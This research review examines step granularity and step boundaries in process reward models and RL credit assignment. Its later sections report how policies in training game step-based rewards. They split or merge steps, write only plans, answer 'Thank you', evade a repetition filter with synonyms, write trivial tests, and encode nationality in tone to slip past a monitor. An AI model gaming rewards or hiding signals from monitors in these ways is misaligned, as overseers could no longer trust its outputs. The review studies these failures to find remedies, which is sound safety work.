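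For agents, *ProCredit* (2026) compares ways of assigning the same reward for progress. The task completion rate was higher when each turn was credited as a whole than when the reward was spread over the turn's tokens, by 8.3 points with a 4-billion-parameter policy and 3.6 points with a 9-billion one. With 35 billion parameters, the two did equally well. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) mixes credit for the whole run with credit for each step. On simulated household tasks, equal amounts of both gave a success rate of 93.1%, compared with 85.9% for whole-run credit alone and 84.6% for step credit alone, so testing each size only on its own would have missed this improvement.

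*Knowing When to Ask* (2026) includes a control that most of these experiments lack, which separates the size of the rewarded unit from how far ahead it is judged. Its method, CARL, gives one reward to each segment between tool calls, based on the state immediately after that segment. On three search benchmarks, a 3-billion-parameter model averaged 35.4 with CARL and 25.1 with credit per token, which was judged over a much longer span. When the researchers kept CARL's segments but judged them by the final outcome, the score fell to 26.0, so most of the gain depended on judging segments by the state right after them. That may not hold for larger models. In a single run with 7 billion parameters on one benchmark, changing how far ahead segments were judged made a difference of only 0.3 points.

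### What final-answer accuracy leaves out

In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) criticise best-of-N accuracy as a test of PRMs. Policies sometimes reach correct answers through flawed reasoning, so picking solutions with correct answers differs from finding wrong steps.

Suppose a policy writes eight solutions to a hard problem. Seven reach a wrong answer, and the eighth reaches the right one because two mistakes cancel out. A strict checker finds a mistake in all eight, so it can only choose at random and picks the right answer about one time in eight. A lenient checker that misses the cancelling mistakes but catches the others picks the right answer every time. It therefore scores higher on best-of-N accuracy, although it catches fewer errors. ProcessBench showed that correct answers with faulty reasoning are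 common on hard problems.

The accuracy of a newly trained policy is even weaker evidence about oversight. In *Segment Policy Optimization*, for example, a segment that contains a false statement can still receive credit, because the credit comes from rollouts.

The experiments that do count errors vary step size too little to find an optimum. Fang and colleagues distinguish how much reasoning each verdict covers from how much earlier text the checker sees. They argue that single operations suit formal calculations, while ordinary prose needs larger blocks because it is hard to split reliably. But on ProcessBench they compared only checking by paragraph with checking in one pass, which can't show whether a size in between works better. Another test changed ProcessBench's step boundaries but pooled merged steps with split ones, so its results don't separate the effects of larger and smaller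 steps.

The best sizes in the other experiments also differ. Chen and colleagues' stronger models did best with a check every two or three steps. If those steps were as long as the ones Belkhiter and colleagues measured, which averaged 28 to 46 tokens, the checks came every 55 to 140 tokens. The best block size for penalising unnecessary reasoning was 350 tokens. There is no reason to expect the same best size for both uses, because search requires discarding bad solutions early, while a length penalty requires estimating how much each block contributes.

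### Does the best size depend on the checker?

Chen and colleagues compared a 7-billion-parameter PRM called every two steps with a 1.5-billion-parameter one called at every step, using the same policy and the same total computation. The larger PRM did worse on small compute budgets and better on large ones. They conclude that, given enough computation, using a stronger checker less often is better. But the comparison changed both the checker and the interval. On large budgets, the same policy also did better with the small PRM when the checks were further apart, so the longer interval could explain some or all of the larger PRM's gain.

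Fact-checking offers a more direct comparison, because researchers can put the same facts to different verifiers in larger or smaller claims. Lu, Ziems and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification*, define the size of a claim as

atomicity = log₂(number of facts in the claim)

The researchers merged single facts in pairs to build claims of up to 16 facts, and also split them into partly trivial statements such as "String exists" (String is a poetry collection). They then measured each verifier's confidence, meaning the gap between the probabilities it assigned to "true" and "false". With retrieved passages as evidence, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model was most confident on claims with one fact, and an older 7-billion Llama model on claims with two. A 3-billion T5 model, fine-tuned for this kind of checking, was most confident on claims with four.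 The best size therefore depended on the verifier, but it didn't simply grow with model size, since the smallest model had the largest best size. The best size also changed when the same model received different evidence.

Confidence correlated strongly with accuracy across these conditions (0.88, where 1 is a perfect correlation), so Lu and colleagues trained a small model to split claims in ways that raised confidence. With Llama 3 as the verifier, this improved accuracy by an average of 12 points on two- and four-fact claims written by Perplexity's search assistant, but lowered it on four-fact claims written by ChatGPT. With retrieved evidence, the trained model's splits produced higher confidence than any of the four fixed ways of splitting, but accuracy was 65.2%, compared with 80.9–88.7% for the fixed ways.

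Even those accuracy figures are hard to interpret. Under the paper's rule, a claim counts as true only if the verifier accepts every piece of it, so the verifier rejects the whole claim if it wrongly rejects one piece. Six of the results for fixed splitting on the four-fact ChatGPT claims are exactly 83.5%, probably because the verifier rejected every claim and most of them were false.

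## Can a model choose its own step boundaries?

Many of those experiments changed step size by merging pieces that line breaks had already separated. Boundaries can also go where the model's probabilities for the next token were spread across several options. Each step would then contain roughly one decision, and its label would show whether that decision was good. Finding these points takes almost no extra computation, because the model calculates the probabilities anyway. So far, there is little evidence that such boundaries help a checker find more errors.

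### Cutting at low-confidence tokens

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptiveStep*, turned this idea into a procedure for training a PRM:

1. A model writes 30 solutions to each problem, and a program records the probability of every token the model sampled.
2. The team sets a threshold so that about 2% of all these tokens fall below it.
3. A step ends at each token below the threshold.
4. The model samples eight rollouts from the end of each step. If at least one reaches the right answer, the step gets a good label.
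5. A second model learns to predict these labels from the question and the solution so far.

The uncertain token is the last one in its step, so the rollouts begin just after the choice. Suppose the threshold is 0.3, and a model working on the wage problem has to combine −60n − 30n. It gives "90" a probability of 70% and "30" a probability of 25%. If it samples "30", which is wrong, the step ends there because 25% is below the threshold, and the rollouts will mostly arrive at 18. If it samples the correct "90", the step continues, because 70% is above the threshold.

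For mathematics, the procedure made 1.5 million cuts in 388,000 solutions, or about four per solution and one every 50 tokens or so. Its steps are only slightly longer on average than the ones Belkhiter and colleagues got by splitting at blank lines. The main difference is where the cuts fall, with only 2.7% at line breaks. Mathematical expressions contain 3.85% of the tokens but 21% of the cuts, and conjunctions contain another 29% of the cuts.

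The share of cuts at line breaks is low partly because line breaks make up only 3.85% of the tokens in those solutions, which came from a Mistral-based model. The share also varies by model: in solutions from a Llama-based model, line breaks were 2.5% of the tokens but 6.7% of the cuts. Cuts were concentrated in mathematical expressions to about the same degree for both models.

Programming solutions averaged 5.69 steps, compared with 14.4 when each line counts as a step. With eight rollouts per step, this reduces the completions per solution from about 115 to about 46, though any rule that produced as few steps would save as much. About 80% of the step boundaries fell in comments, mostly in comments that plan the next lines of code. That is only slightly more than comments' share of the text, since by Liu and colleagues' own counts comments make up 74% of the tokens and 20% of the lines,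 although they write that comments are 19% of the tokens.

### Does it matter where the cuts fall?

Liu and colleagues compared their PRMs with *Math-Shepherd* and ER-PRM, another model trained on rollouts. The better of their PRMs was best at choosing among finished solutions in three of four comparisons, and they reported that producing its training data took less than 70% of the resources needed for either of the others. But ER-PRM used 16 rollouts per step instead of eight, and *Math-Shepherd* used several models to produce its data. The training problems also differed, which probably helped the two older PRMs on competition problems. Because of these differences, the comparison can't show that the cutting rule alone produced the savings or the accuracy.

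The team also used each PRM to choose the next token whenever the policy's confidence was low. On school word problems, the new PRM raised one policy's accuracy from 77.1% to 79.5%, while *Math-Shepherd* lowered it to 75.7%. This test favours the new PRM because it was trained to give scores at low-confidence positions, whereas the older PRMs normally give theirs at line breaks. On programming problems, the gain from 26.3% to 28.0% is three problems out of 175.

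Liu and colleagues based the 2% threshold on Daniel Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow* rather than on the data. They cite the book for the claim that deep thinking makes up 2% of human thinking, and they report no results for other percentages.

One test compares positions more directly. Liu and colleagues had their trained PRMs score solutions at either low-confidence tokens or five random positions, then pick the best of 64. One PRM scored 90.45% with low-confidence positions and 90.22% with random ones. The other did better with random positions, 86.96% against 85.82%. Liu and colleagues present this as a strength because it means the PRMs can judge a solution from almost any position. But it also means low-confidence positions had no clear advantage for scoring. They could still make better training data, but the team didn't test this by training another PRM on the same solutions with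 random or line-break cuts.

Gao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Segment-Aligned Policy Optimization for Multi-Modal Reasoning*, did vary the cutting rule during training, though they trained a policy and not a checker. Their method rewards only the final answer. A second model estimates the expected reward at each boundary, and all the tokens in a segment share the same credit. They place boundaries by entropy, which measures how evenly the probability is spread over the possible next tokens:

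H = −Σ p(v) log p(v)

The sum runs over every token v that could come next. In the wage example, with probabilities of 70%, 25% and 5%, the entropy is about 0.75 whichever number the model samples. An entropy rule therefore treats the right and wrong solutions alike at that point, unlike a rule based on the sampled token's probability.

The table shows the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter model on three sets of problems with images, after training with each rule.

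| Cutting rule | Geo3K | LogicVista | MathVerse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line breaks | 41.6% | 46.1% | 42.1% |
| Prompted headings ("Step 1", "Step 2") | 41.6% | 48.1% | 42.8% |
| Fixed number of low-probability tokens per segment | 44.4% | 45.0% | 41.6% |
| The 30% of tokens with the highest entropy | 52.8% | 47.3% | 45.8% |

The entropy rule has a large lead only on Geo3K, a set of geometry problems. Gao and colleagues also used accuracy on the Geo3K test problems to compare different percentages, and 30% did best, so the reported lead is probably inflated. The other rules may not have had equally good settings. After training on Geo3K with line breaks or prompted headings, the model scored slightly below the 42.6% it had scored before training.

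The rules also produce steps of very different sizes. Cutting at 30% of tokens leaves segments that average about three tokens, shorter than most equations. So the comparison can't separate the effect of where the cuts fall from the effect of how many there are.

### Confident mistakes

Low-confidence cuts work best if models make their mistakes where they are unsure. Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Cliff Tokens* by sampling 64 rollouts from every token of a solution and looking for sudden drops in the success rate. A drop counted only if it exceeded 10 percentage points by more than sampling noise would explain, which in practice meant at least 18 to 24 points. In one solution, the model had to factorise 1,092, which is 2 × 2 × 3 × 7 × 13. It wrote a 7 where the 3 belonged, and most rollouts after that token failed.

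Across seven models of up to 8 billion parameters, they found 709 such drops. They counted the model as nearly certain if it wrote its most likely token and the entropy was below 0.056, which means one token had a probability of at least 99%.

| Model | Tokens where the model was less than nearly certain | Drops at those tokens | Drops where the model was nearly certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 36% | 70% | 30% |
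| Qwen3-4B | 26% | 56% | 44% |
| Qwen3-8B | 31% | 52% | 48% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 26% | 91% | 9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 26% | 80% | 17% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33% | 78% | 22% |

(The Llama-3.2-3B row omits a few drops at very unlikely tokens.)

Uncertainty therefore helps locate mistakes, since in every model the uncertain tokens account for much more than their share of the drops in success rate. But a rule that cuts at only 2% of tokens reaches a small part of those drops, and the larger models in both families made a higher share of their mistakes with near certainty. If that trend continues beyond 8 billion parameters, low-confidence cuts will isolate fewer of the mistakes that stronger models make. The other mistakes should still lower the success rate at the end of the step that contains them, but the labels will be less precise.

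These drops also don't always mark errors. In one solution to an AIME problem, the success rate fell from 69% to 34% at one token and from 44% to 16% at another, but the arithmetic mistake was at neither token. The model then wrote "But wait", corrected its arithmetic and reached the right answer. Of the 358 solutions with at least one drop, 32% still ended correctly. As with other rollout labels, a drop shows only that the policy became less likely to reach the right answer.

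Other studies also link entropy to errors, though not precisely. *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) reports that entropy rises around the point where reasoning starts to fail and is higher on average in invalid segments than in valid ones. *REWIND* (2026) compares ways of using entropy to tell right answers from wrong ones in about 10,000 responses to MATH500 problems. The average entropy of a response was a better guide (AUROC 0.746) than the entropy of its most uncertain token (0.677).

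Asking the model how confident it is works much worse. In *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026), four models rated their confidence as they reasoned. At the first wrong step, their average ratings were between 95% and 100%. Their confidence that the whole solution was on track fell by 10 points or more at that step in at most 8.7% of wrong solutions. Token probabilities evidently contain information that is missing from the models' stated confidence.

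### Combining uncertainty with words and sentences

Belkhiter and colleagues object to entropy rules for two reasons. Uncertain tokens often come close together, so cutting at all of them can break up an equation. The rules also need access to the model's probabilities, which a company may not provide. In *Believe Your Model* (2026), cutting wherever entropy exceeded 0.672 produced steps that were too short, so the team added a minimum length of 200. Methods that rely on the model's uncertainty thus produce steps of about three tokens, 50 tokens or more than 200, depending on their other settings.

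In *Pinpointing Crucial Steps*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2025) use uncertainty only to find candidate places to cut. They take the 5% of tokens with the highest entropy and keep those that signal a new phase of reasoning, such as "thus", "however" or "first". They then require a minimum distance between cuts and move each cut to a sentence boundary, so a cut could no longer fall in the middle of −60n − 30n. Their full method averaged 51.4% on four mathematics benchmarks, compared with 44.8% for GRPO, but it also changes the rewards, training data and training schedule, and they don't test the cutting rule separately.

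Certain words may be enough to mark step boundaries without measuring entropy. In *Promoting Efficient Reasoning with Verifiable Stepwise Reward*, Yue, Dong and colleagues (2025) split solutions at words from a list that includes "however", "so" and "wait", with similar rules about spacing and sentences. They also skip the opening of each solution, where the model usually restates the problem. They considered using a second model to find the boundaries but decided it would add uncertainty.

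*Mitigating Overthinking through Reasoning Shaping* (Song, Wei and colleagues, 2025) compared keywords with confidence as the rule for cutting reasoning into segments and found almost no difference. It trains a policy to reason more briefly by penalising solutions with more segments than others to the same problem. Its confidence rule cuts where the smoothed probability of the text reaches a low point, but excludes digits and single characters, where confidence is often low for other reasons. *AdaptiveStep*, by contrast, makes a fifth of its cuts inside mathematical expressions.

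Accuracy was 64.91% with the confidence rule and 64.72% with keywords, a difference of two answers out of 1,080. Responses averaged 3,415 tokens with confidence and 3,477 with keywords. The two runs also used different penalty weights, and the team reported the best result from each. Keywords are simpler and take less computation, but each language needs its own list. The confidence rule needs no list and has no measurable disadvantage, at least for shortening answers.

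### Learning boundaries from examples

A model can also learn where people put boundaries. *When to Retrieve During Reasoning* (2026) describes a small classifier trained on reasoning in which annotators had marked the end of each complete inference. The annotators had instructions not to mark every sentence, and their segments average 127 tokens, compared with 23 for single sentences. The system uses the classifier's boundaries to decide when to search for documents. On 412 held-out examples, these boundaries matched the annotators' with an F1 of 94.2%. This high score shows that the classifier imitates the annotators well, but not whether they chose good places for checking.

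*Semantic Step Prediction* (2026) puts a special marker token between steps in the training data, and the model learns to predict it along with the ordinary words. A second training objective penalises sharp turns between one change in the model's internal state, zₖ − zₖ₋₁, and the next, zₖ₊₁ − zₖ, where zₖ is the state at marker k. The state at each marker is thus supposed to summarise the model's progress. But somebody still has to divide the training data into steps, and the model learns that division. The second objective does not reward the model for placing markers that make errors easier to find.

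### Frozen models and rewarded ones

In *AdaptiveStep*, the model that determines the step boundaries is frozen and writes its solutions before the PRM exists, so the PRM's scores cannot influence the boundaries. Any bad boundaries are accidental. A policy in training whose reward depends on the steps could instead learn bad boundaries because they raise its reward.

Some policies write their own step boundaries. *Towards Generalizable Reasoning* (2026) prompts the policy to put numbered tags around each step and then rewards the steps. Moving the tags changes the steps, even if the reasoning stays the same. Ordinary words and punctuation can also change the steps. Yoon, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *PACR*, end a step at every line break or full stop, merging fragments of fewer than five tokens into the step before. In one version, the reward includes the share of steps that raise the policy's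 probability of the right answer. Joining two sentences with a comma changes that share. A policy doesn't need to plan these changes, because training reinforces whatever scores well. Rahman and colleagues saw their policy split simple operations into many steps when they rewarded the average step score.

Models' formatting also varies when no reward encourages it. In an experiment reported in *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal* (2026), the prompt told models to put each step on its own line, but the program that divided the text looked for blank lines. A model that followed the instruction exactly could appear to have written a single step. The rule excluded between 0% and 14% of solutions, depending on the model. Someone can find and fix this fault once for a frozen model, but the formatting of a model still in training may keep changing.

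Entropy boundaries are harder to move deliberately, since the policy doesn't write them. But if the program recalculates them from the policy's current probabilities, as Gao and colleagues do, they still shift as training changes those probabilities. *PRPO* (2026), which splits the reasoning at entropy peaks and scores the segments with a PRM, argues that training makes these boundaries clearer. It cites earlier work in which the most uncertain tokens became more uncertain during training while the others stayed about the same. That evidence comes from particular training runs, and a different reward could have a different effect.

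The effect of the policy's confidence on step length also depends on the form of the threshold. Cutting at the top 30% of tokens always gives about 30 cuts per hundred tokens, however confident the policy becomes. With a fixed threshold such as 0.672, a policy that became more confident overall would get fewer and longer steps. If a frozen copy of the model calculated the probabilities instead, the policy's own confidence would no longer affect the boundaries, but the policy could still influence them indirectly through the text it writes.

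## How do models in training exploit the way steps are counted?

A model in training benefits from moving a step boundary only if the move raises its reward, which depends on how the training procedure combines the step scores into one number. Suppose the procedure averages them, and the process reward model (PRM) accepts four of a solution's five steps. The mean score is 4/5, or 0.80. If the model in training splits each accepted step into four smaller ones and the PRM accepts them all, 16 of the 17 steps are accepted and the mean rises to 0.94, although the reasoning is the same and still includes the wrong step.

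| Way of combining scores | Fewer steps | More steps | What pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 4 of 5 good: 0.80 | 16 of 17 good: 0.94 | Splitting good steps |
| Sum | 5 steps at 0.9: 4.5 | 20 steps at 0.9: 18 | Splitting any step with a positive score |
| Product | 5 steps at 0.98: 0.90 | 20 steps at 0.98: 0.67 | Merging steps |
| Minimum | Lowest score 0.2 | Lowest score 0.2 | Neither, if the lowest score stays the same |

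Multiplying step scores rewards merging steps only if the PRM ignores step size. A well-calibrated PRM that gives a step a 98% chance of being right should give each quarter of it about 99.5%, and four of those multiply back to 98%. But ordinary PRM training doesn't guarantee this. If small steps get the same 0.98 as large ones, the policy gets a higher product by merging them.

Taking the minimum step score can also favour solutions with fewer steps. A process reward model (PRM) sometimes gives a sound step a low score by mistake, and a solution with more steps is more likely to receive at least one such score.

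How a PRM scores the steps after an error can reverse these incentives. In the misread wage solution, the second step is wrong and everything after it is valid algebra. A PRM that judges each step on its own accepts two of the three coarse steps (0.67) and five of the six single moves (0.83), so writing out the algebra raises the wrong solution's mean score. If every step after the first error counts as wrong, the same change lowers the mean from 0.33 to 0.17. The policy could still raise the mean by adding unnecessary valid steps before the error.

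### Splitting steps to dilute mistakes

Rahman and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-parameter policy with four rewards, all based on a PRM that outputs an explanation and a verdict for each step, then an overall verdict. They used GRPO, which converts each reward into an advantage by subtracting the average reward for the group of solutions to that problem and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Training makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. In the table, n is the number of steps, k is the number the PRM accepts, and y is 1 if the overall verdict is favourable and 0 if not. Accuracy is the average over MATH500 and two years of AIME problems.

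| Reward | How it works | Accuracy | How the policy exploited the step count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | y | 41.1% | The count doesn't enter the reward |
| Step-augmented | 0.4 × k/n + 0.6 × y | Lowest of the four | Split its steps |
| Selective Advantage | Verdict-only advantage, applied only to steps whose own verdict agrees with it | 44.0% | Split its steps, if there was no step penalty |
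| Global Step-Reward | 0.8 × verdict-only advantage + 0.2 × an advantage from step scores of ±1/n | 41.2% | Packed everything into one step, if there was no step penalty |

With the step-augmented reward, the number of steps and the reward rose together throughout training. One problem asks for the sum of all bases above 9 in which 17 divides 97 (the answer is 70). The policy used 19 reasoning steps to solve it after 80 training steps, and 39 after 270. Rewriting 17 as b + 7 went from one step to three: mentioning the number, expanding it and simplifying it. The longer solution also wrongly lists 14 among the divisors of 56 greater than 16, then corrects this two steps later.

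One rejected step lowers the reward by 0.021 in a solution of 19 steps and by 0.010 in a solution of 39. That difference is small, but GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which magnifies small differences when every solution in the group gets the same verdict. Suppose half the solutions in such a group have one rejected step in 19 and the other half have one in 39. The longer ones get an advantage of +1 and the shorter ones −1. Under the verdict-only reward, right solutions also get +1 and wrong ones −1 when a group is evenly divided between them. So the 40% weight on the share of correct steps understates how strongly that share can influence training.

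Selective Advantage is meant to stop training from penalising the sound lines of a failed solution. In the wage solution with the algebra slip, only the slip would get the negative advantage. But without a step penalty, solutions kept getting longer. The PRM struggled with the long ones and rejected few of their steps, so training had almost nothing to penalise when one of them failed.

The 44.0% presumably comes from a version with a step penalty, though Rahman and colleagues don't give the penalty's size. Its lead over the verdict-only reward is also fragile. One AIME problem moves the three-set average by 1.1 points, so the lead amounts to between two and three problems. In the paper's main results, the verdict-only reward averages 45.1% on the same three sets, higher than either figure here. The evidence that policies split their steps is much stronger than the evidence about which reward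 is best.

### Packing a solution into one step

Global Step-Reward gives each correct step a score of 1/n, so a solution whose steps are all correct has a total of 1 however many steps it has. That ought to remove the incentive to split. But the method also subtracts μ, the average step score across all the sampled solutions, and does so once for every step. Before the final scaling, the total is

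n × (1/n − μ) = 1 − nμ

If the penalty per step, μ, is 0.1, a correct solution in ten steps gets 0 and the same solution in one step gets 0.9. The policy learned to put its whole solution inside a single pair of step tags. The process reward model (PRM) still tried to divide the text between the tags, but it usually accepted the first piece, which was enough to keep the advantage positive.

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, ran into the same problem with a different method. Their program cuts steps at blank lines. In one version, they subtracted the average step score of the other solutions to the same problem, again once per step. Solutions with more steps lost more, so the policy learned to stop writing blank lines. In their example, the task is to find the median to the base of a triangle with two sides of 34 and a base of 32. The correct answer is 30. The policy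 places one of the 34-unit sides along an axis but gives it a length of 32, and gets √545, or about 23.3. The set-up, the contradiction and the final calculation are all in one very long step, so the PRM can give them only one score.

The fix was to subtract a single constant from each token's total, so the deduction no longer grows with the number of steps. This kind of flaw is easy to miss because the baseline is usually there only to reduce noise. The flaw can also favor longer solutions. If most steps scored below zero, subtracting their average would add to the reward at each step, so the model could raise its reward by writing more steps.

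The policy in *ExpRL* also stopped dividing many of its solutions into steps, for reasons that are less clear. *ExpRL* used the heading marker "###" to divide solutions into segments because 98.3% of the base model's solutions contained at least one. A judge compared each prefix with a reference solution and scored it from 0 to 1. The first segment's advantage was its score minus the final score, and each later segment's advantage was the change in score it produced. After training, a large fraction of solutions had one segment or no marker at all.

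The team mainly blames length clipping, which gave zero reward to any response over the 16,384-token limit. Responses grew steadily during training, then became much shorter once they started to hit the limit. In a run without clipping, the policy kept a much wider range of step counts. But that run also used a different version of the model, so clipping may not be the only cause of the difference.

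The reward formula may have contributed to the markers' disappearance. If a solution's prefixes score 0.25, 0.5 and 1, its segments get advantages of −0.75, +0.25 and +0.5, so training discourages the first segment even though the solution keeps improving. A solution with only one segment gets s₁ − s₁ = 0 and avoids that penalty. It also gets no other feedback from the judge, so the process reward effectively stops working once the markers disappear. This problem did not show up as lower accuracy. After a second stage of training on final answers, the model solved 63.4% of AIME 2026 problems, compared with 58.8% for a model trained on final answers in both stages.

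### Scoring a solution by its worst step

Reinforcement learning usually credits each step with the sum of its own reward and all later ones. When Cheng and colleagues did this with PRM scores, training collapsed at training step 25. By training step 80, the policy averaged about 30% on five mathematics benchmarks, down from 39.5% before training.

The policy exploited the kind of step as well as the number of steps. The process reward model (PRM) gave high scores to steps that restated the problem or planned an approach, and low scores to incorrect calculations. Summing these scores made planning steps more likely and calculations less likely, until the policy only planned and never solved anything. When asked to compute 1/cos²10° + 1/sin²20° + 1/sin²40°, which equals 12, it wrote seven steps, each with a heading, about which identities one might use, and never gave a number. Each step was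 reasonable advice, so a checker looking for false statements would have found little to reject.

Their method, PURE, replaces the sum with a minimum. If step w has the lowest score, the credit for step t is

- the score of step w, if t is at or before w
- zero, if t comes after w

Earlier steps share the penalty because they led to the worst step, and later steps don't change it. Extra good steps can't make up for a bad one. In practice, the program uses a weighted sum that puts nearly all the weight on the lowest score, so splitting steps can still raise the reward very slightly. With the paper's settings, scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2 combine to 0.201. Splitting each of the two good steps into four raises that to 0.205.

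Training with the minimum stayed stable for more than 200 steps and raised the five-benchmark average to 48.3%, the same as training on known answers. (The paper prints 49.3%, which doesn't match its five scores.) It needed only about 30% as many training steps to reach the same accuracy on MATH500. At around step 270, however, the PRM's scores kept rising while the share of correct answers fell sharply, because the policy had started to reply with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing at all.

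The team calls these "0 step" answers and attributes them to the PRM scoring each step from only the question and the text so far, with no information that nothing will follow. A polite phrase contains no mistake, so it gets a high score. Using the lowest step score as the score for the whole solution probably makes this more attractive, since every further statement can only lower the score or leave it unchanged. A rule based only on the worst step has to be combined with some other way to detect that the solution is missing.

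When the team added a reward for correct final answers on 800 of its 8,000 problems, training stayed stable and average accuracy across five test sets rose to 53.3%. That average overstates the improvement, because 4.5 of the five points gained came from one small test set, AMC 2023, where accuracy rose from 60.0% to 82.5%. The average on the other four sets rose by only 0.6 points. The combined rewards also did better with two other base models, by 2 and 3 points. Preventing the slide into empty answers seems to be the more reliable benefit.

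Even then, the balance between the two rewards mattered. With the process rewards doubled, another policy collapsed at training step 365, within five updates of the first warning signs. It had started writing very long, repetitive responses that still ended in an answer the checker accepted. Marking responses as wrong when a detector found repetition didn't help much, because the policy learned to repeat itself in near-synonyms that the detector missed.

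### Making steps longer instead

A policy can also raise its reward without moving any step boundaries if the PRM gives wordy steps higher scores. *CoLD* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested for this bias by lengthening steps without changing their meaning or correctness, either by repeating text or by having another model rewrite it at greater length. The PRM consistently gave the longer versions higher scores.

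Splitting reasoning into shorter steps would reduce the bonus for length, which might partly offset the gain from having more steps. Where the reward already favours one large step, the length bonus would favour it too. Nobody measured the two effects together in these experiments.

The obvious correction is to subtract a penalty proportional to length. On its own, this made the solutions the PRM picked about 10% shorter, but accuracy hardly changed (58.2% against 57.9%, averaged over two sets of problems). *CoLD* adds a second model that learns to predict the part of the score that comes from length and wordiness, and trains the PRM so that its scores correlate less with length. With all three parts, the chosen solutions were 41% shorter and accuracy rose to 61.5%. This gain was for one solution-writing model, and for the other two tested it was about one point.

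These tests involve choosing among 16 finished solutions, so no policy is being trained to raise its PRM score. Zheng and colleagues also used the corrected scores to train a 1.5-billion-parameter policy, which became more accurate on MATH500 and wrote shorter solutions. A longer training run could still produce other stylistic habits that the PRM scores highly. The policy that repeated itself in synonyms had learned to evade a filter for one such habit.

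### Schemes that need more than one step

Besides gaining from how it divides or words its text, the policy can use one step to set up a reward in a later one. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) call this multi-step reward hacking, and define it as an undesired strategy that needs at least two steps to get a high reward. In their work, a step ends when the policy gets a reward or a response from its environment, so it is typically a turn or a tool call.

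In one experiment, a model wrote tests for a programming task, then wrote code that had to pass them. A judge rewarded the tests for being correct, but not for covering the task. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write tests that all had the same correct output, then trivial code that passed them. Because every test was valid, a checker that looked only at correctness would have approved the first step.

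Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages this because the first step gets credit for the reward earned in the second. MONA, which stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", cuts that link. It trains each step to maximise only

immediate reward + approval

where approval is an overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be later. The overseer has to make that estimate without observing what the step leads to. The policy can still learn to plan ahead, but only through plans that look sensible to the overseer. In the programming task, the policy trained this way earned less of the measured reward and wrote code that did much better on separate, high-quality tests. Both policies had the same feedback on each step and differed only in whether later rewards counted towards earlier steps.

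A second experiment shows that a step-by-step checker may have little evidence to work with. A model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then made a decision from the rewritten version alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. Under ordinary training, the model learned to hide the nationality in the tone of the rewritten application. It described a Welsh teacher's finances favourably and an English teacher's identical finances as a cause for concern. A monitor that looked for mentions of nationality found almost nothing. With MONA, changing the nationality did not change the decisions.

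The approval has to be a judgement of the step itself. When Farquhar and colleagues replaced it with the result of letting a frozen copy of the model finish the task, the hidden signals came back, because the frozen copy also responded to the tone. This rules out rollout labels like those in *Math-Shepherd*, because they make a step's reward depend on what the model does later, which MONA is designed to prevent.

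MONA offers no protection within a step, so what it can prevent depends on step size. In the programming task, the policy could still cheat entirely within the second step by writing code that recognises each test and returns the expected output. If the policy wrote the tests and the code in one turn, the original scheme would also fit inside a single step. Farquhar and colleagues therefore advise developers to shrink steps to the largest size they can evaluate accurately, and to keep them well below the size at which one step could do unacceptable damage. They expect this to be a strong constraint for systems far more capable than people, and don't know how small the steps would have to be.

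Smaller steps have a drawback under MONA too, because the policy loses the benefit of any effective strategy that the overseer can't recognise as promising. For this reason, Farquhar and colleagues didn't recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025 and suggested better monitoring instead.

MONA also needs an overseer with good foresight. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) examines this in a small grid world where an agent should push one box into a hole but can score twice by blocking a camera. In the original data, an agent with ordinary training cheated 91.5% of the time, while an agent trained with MONA and an ideal overseer never cheated and did the intended task 99.9% of the time. With a learned overseer, Heath's best agent also never cheated, but it did the task only 11.9% of the time. It had trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment.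 Since it had barely learned to push boxes, it probably hadn't learned to block the camera either, so the absence of cheating is little evidence that MONA works with a learned overseer.

### Which remedies hold up?

Step penalties are the most direct remedy, but they need to discourage too few steps as well as too many. *Beyond Token Length* (2025) describes a reward for correct answers in few steps, where each paragraph counts as a step. The team chose this because penalising tokens could lead a policy to stop reasoning altogether late in training. But a policy can reduce its paragraph count by deleting blank lines, as happened in Cheng and colleagues' work. A penalty on extra steps does not prevent that, and could encourage it.

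Capping the reward for steps may be safer than penalising them. In *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning* (2026), one reward function gave a fixed bonus for at least three lines of reasoning, whether or not the answer was right, which could encourage padding. The trained policy averaged 6.1 lines on school word problems, but correct answers had more lines than wrong ones (6.5 against 5.5) and a larger share of lines with arithmetic (63% against 51%), which suggests the policy wasn't simply adding filler. The bonus also stops growing at the third line, so it gave the policy no reason to write a fourth. This result is reassuring about capped rewards but provides little evidence about rewards that sum or average step scores.

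Preventing the policy from choosing where steps end blocks the easiest exploits. *Save the Good Prefix* (2026) separates steps by numbered headings that the policy writes, and it lists as a limitation that the policy could split large steps into tiny ones to increase the amount of rewarded text. Blocks of a fixed number of tokens prevent this, but the policy can still add blocks of harmless filler, which dilute a bad block if the reward is an average. The policy can also add steps in Lean, where the grammar determines where a tactic ends but not how many tactics the policy writes.

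The reward can also ignore the steps and depend only on the PRM's verdict, as in Rahman and colleagues' verdict-only version. The PRM still works through the steps, but the policy gains nothing by changing their number. This needs a capable checker. On the same three test sets, a PRM that explained each judgement led to 41.1% accuracy, one that gave only step labels and a verdict led to 34.0%, and one that gave only the verdict led to 33.5%. So most of the benefit came from the explanations, and step labels without them added almost nothing.

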